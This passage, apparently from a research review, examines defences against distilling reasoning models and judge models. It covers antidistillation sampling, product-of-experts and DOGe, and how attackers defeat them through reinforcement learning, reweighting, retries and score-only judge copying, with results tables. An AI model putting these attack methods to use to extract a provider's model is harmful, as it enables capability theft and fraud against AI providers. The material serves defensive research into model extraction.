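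Product-of-experts was also easier to set up. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the 3-billion-parameter proxy with a proxy half that size and left the strength unchanged, antidistillation sampling cut the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K to 21%. They had to roughly halve the strength to bring accuracy back to 82%. With product-of-experts, the teacher still scored 78% without adjustment, but its student also did better, scoring 45% when passive and 53% when adaptive.

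The doubt about Dao and colleagues' adapter also applies to the reasoning behind product-of-experts, because Zhan and colleagues moved teachers in roughly the same direction to make them easier to distil. The results don't directly contradict each other, since the experiments differ in many ways. For example, Zhan and colleagues' students learned from the teacher's probabilities. But the results suggest that the likelihood gap between teacher and proxy is a poor guide to what helps a student.

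### Reinforcement learning after distillation

All the students described so far stop training once they have learned from the teacher. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a serious attacker would continue with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts each problem many times and is trained to make its correct attempts more likely. This requires problems with checkable answers and a lot of computing power, but no further access to the teacher.

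Javaheri and colleagues give evidence that combining distillation with reinforcement learning works better than either alone. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 19.8% on three sets of mathematics problems after distillation from an undefended teacher, 24.3% after reinforcement learning alone and 30.5% after both. They explain this by noting that distillation did more than reinforcement learning to raise how often a model solves a problem at least once in many attempts. A student that finds the right solution once in a hundred attempts still scores badly on a test, but reinforcement learning can build on that one success. The same reasoning would explain why a defence could leave a student with a very low score after distillation but still able to improve through reinforcement learning.

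The main test of antidistillation sampling used a Qwen2.5-0.5B student and a Qwen2.5-1.5B teacher that had itself undergone reinforcement learning (RL). A second test used a Llama-3.2-3B student, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and harder training problems. The weak, medium and strong settings reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. The table shows average accuracy in percent on the three problem sets, before and after RL.

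| | Qwen, before RL | Qwen, after RL | Llama, before RL | Llama, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Undefended teacher | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Weak defence | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Medium defence | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| Strong defence | 13.1 | 34.3 | – | – |

With Qwen, the weak and medium settings lowered the student's accuracy by 3.1 and 7.3 points at first, and reinforcement learning removed the whole difference. But the first row shows that a student that never saw the teacher reached 40.3% by reinforcement learning alone. Distillation from the undefended teacher added only 0.3 points, so there was almost no gain for the defence to remove, which makes the recovery much less impressive. Javaheri and colleagues' claim has better support on Minerva Math, one of the three sets, where distillation added 2.5 points after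 reinforcement learning and students of the weakly and moderately defended teachers kept nearly all of that gain.

The Llama results, by contrast, favour the defence. After reinforcement learning, distillation from the undefended teacher added 3.6 points, but students distilled from the defended teacher finished 2.0 and 2.9 points below a student that had never seen the teacher. The attacker would have done better not to distil. The title's "easily break" doesn't fit this test. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that the defence can sometimes work, but suggest that the students may have done worse because their teacher was worse. A comparison with a teacher made equally inaccurate in some other way would test this. Either way, the defence lowers the teacher's accuracy by a tenth, which the researchers consider too much for a commercial service.

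They also report that after reinforcement learning, students gained about as much from the reasoning summaries that commercial services publish as from full reasoning.

### Copying a judge

Some companies use a language model to grade other models' answers, and a rival may want to copy that ability. In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected scores from such a judge and trained small student models on them. The attacker, who saw only the judge's text output, asked it to score single answers and inferred from those scores how it would compare two answers or rank several.

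They tested a defence by retraining the judge's last layer with DOGe's method. The next table shows the copied judge's accuracy in percent.

| | Exact score | Comparing two answers | Ranking several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B student, no defence | 49.9 | 80.3 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B student, with defence | 49.8 | 80.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B student, no defence | 36.2 | 73.0 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B student, with defence | 36.0 | 72.3 | 41.1 |

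The defence never lowered the student's performance by more than 1.5 points, even though the attacker did nothing to counter it. We would expect this from the hard-label floor. A score is a very short answer, and the defence can't change it much if the judge is to keep grading correctly. DOGe distorts the reasoning before the final answer, so an attacker who collects only scores sees little of the distortion.

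The test is less informative about how strong the defence was, because Sun and colleagues ran only their own attack, with and without the retrained layer. They did not also train an ordinary student on the same judge's outputs, which would have shown whether the layer could impair distillation at all.

### What is left for the defender?

Antidistillation sampling and product-of-experts still lowered the adaptive student's accuracy in Allouah and colleagues' tests. On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered both the student's and the teacher's accuracy by about five points, while product-of-experts lowered the student's by about seven and the teacher's by about six. Libon and colleagues also found that the student lost roughly as much accuracy as the teacher after their best cleaning. Passive students had lost four or five times as much as the teacher under antidistillation sampling, so a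 small effort by the attacker removes most, but not all, of the defence's advantage.

Those few points are a larger share of the attacker's potential gain than they seem. In Fang and colleagues' tests, the same Llama student reached 46.85% on GSM8K by training on the dataset's own solutions. Training on the undefended teacher's outputs gave a score about ten points higher. The adaptive student's score was about five points above that baseline with antidistillation sampling and three with product-of-experts. On MATH, a student that Allouah and colleagues trained only on questions and final answers reached 11.25%. The undefended teacher added about four points to that, and the adaptive student kept about two of them under each defence. The GSM8K comparison is again rough because it combines results from two research groups, but the defences seem to have removed around half the gain or more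 on both datasets.

Stronger settings hold up better against retries, but they can make the teacher too unreliable to sell. At one of the highest strengths that Libon and colleagues tried, the teacher failed a third of the problems 16 times in a row, and extra queries made almost no difference to the student.

The defences can also make an attack more expensive. Doubling 5,231 short queries costs very little. Doubling a campaign of the size that Anthropic alleged in February would add 16 million exchanges, raising the average for each fraudulent account from fewer than 700 to over 1,300. The extra exchanges would cost the attacker money and give the provider more activity to detect. But honest users have to retry as well, and the provider pays for the extra computation on every answer. Raising everyone's costs in the same proportion is hardly worthwhile if the attacker is a well-funded laboratory.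 The defence would be more worthwhile if the provider applied it only to accounts it already suspects.

Javaheri and colleagues point out that many existing training pipelines already follow distillation with reinforcement learning. An attacker who was already going to use one of these would not have to spend more because of the defence.

Each successful attack needed some way to tell good answers from bad, which is a more promising limit for the defender. The retries depended on known solutions, the reweighting on examples the attacker had kept back, and the reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. These are common in mathematics and programming but mostly unavailable for legal advice, fiction and conversation, and none of the three groups tested antidistillation sampling on such material. Deleting repetition would still work there, since it doesn't require knowing the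 answer.

The tests also covered few models and few defences. The teachers used to test antidistillation sampling and product-of-experts had at most 7 billion parameters, and the students had at most 3 billion. None of these papers tested an adaptive attacker against Fang and colleagues' matrix, Zhan and colleagues' undistillable teachers, Dao and colleagues' adapter or the shared random numbers of Diao and colleagues. They also did not test an attacker who cleans the text, reweights it and then uses reinforcement learning, although an attacker could do all three.

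The defender could adapt too. Both defences in Allouah and colleagues' tests correspond to the teacher's best reply to a student that doesn't react. In the full game, the teacher knows that the student will reweight the answers, and for a given $\eta$ it should minimise the average over prompts of

$$\log\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta v(x,y)}$$

With $\eta=1$, an answer of value 4 counts about seven times as much in this sum as an answer of value 2, so the teacher should suppress the few most useful answers much more strongly than either defence does. Those may well be the answers that customers most want. Allouah and colleagues prove that an optimal pair of strategies exists, but they don't build a defence from it.
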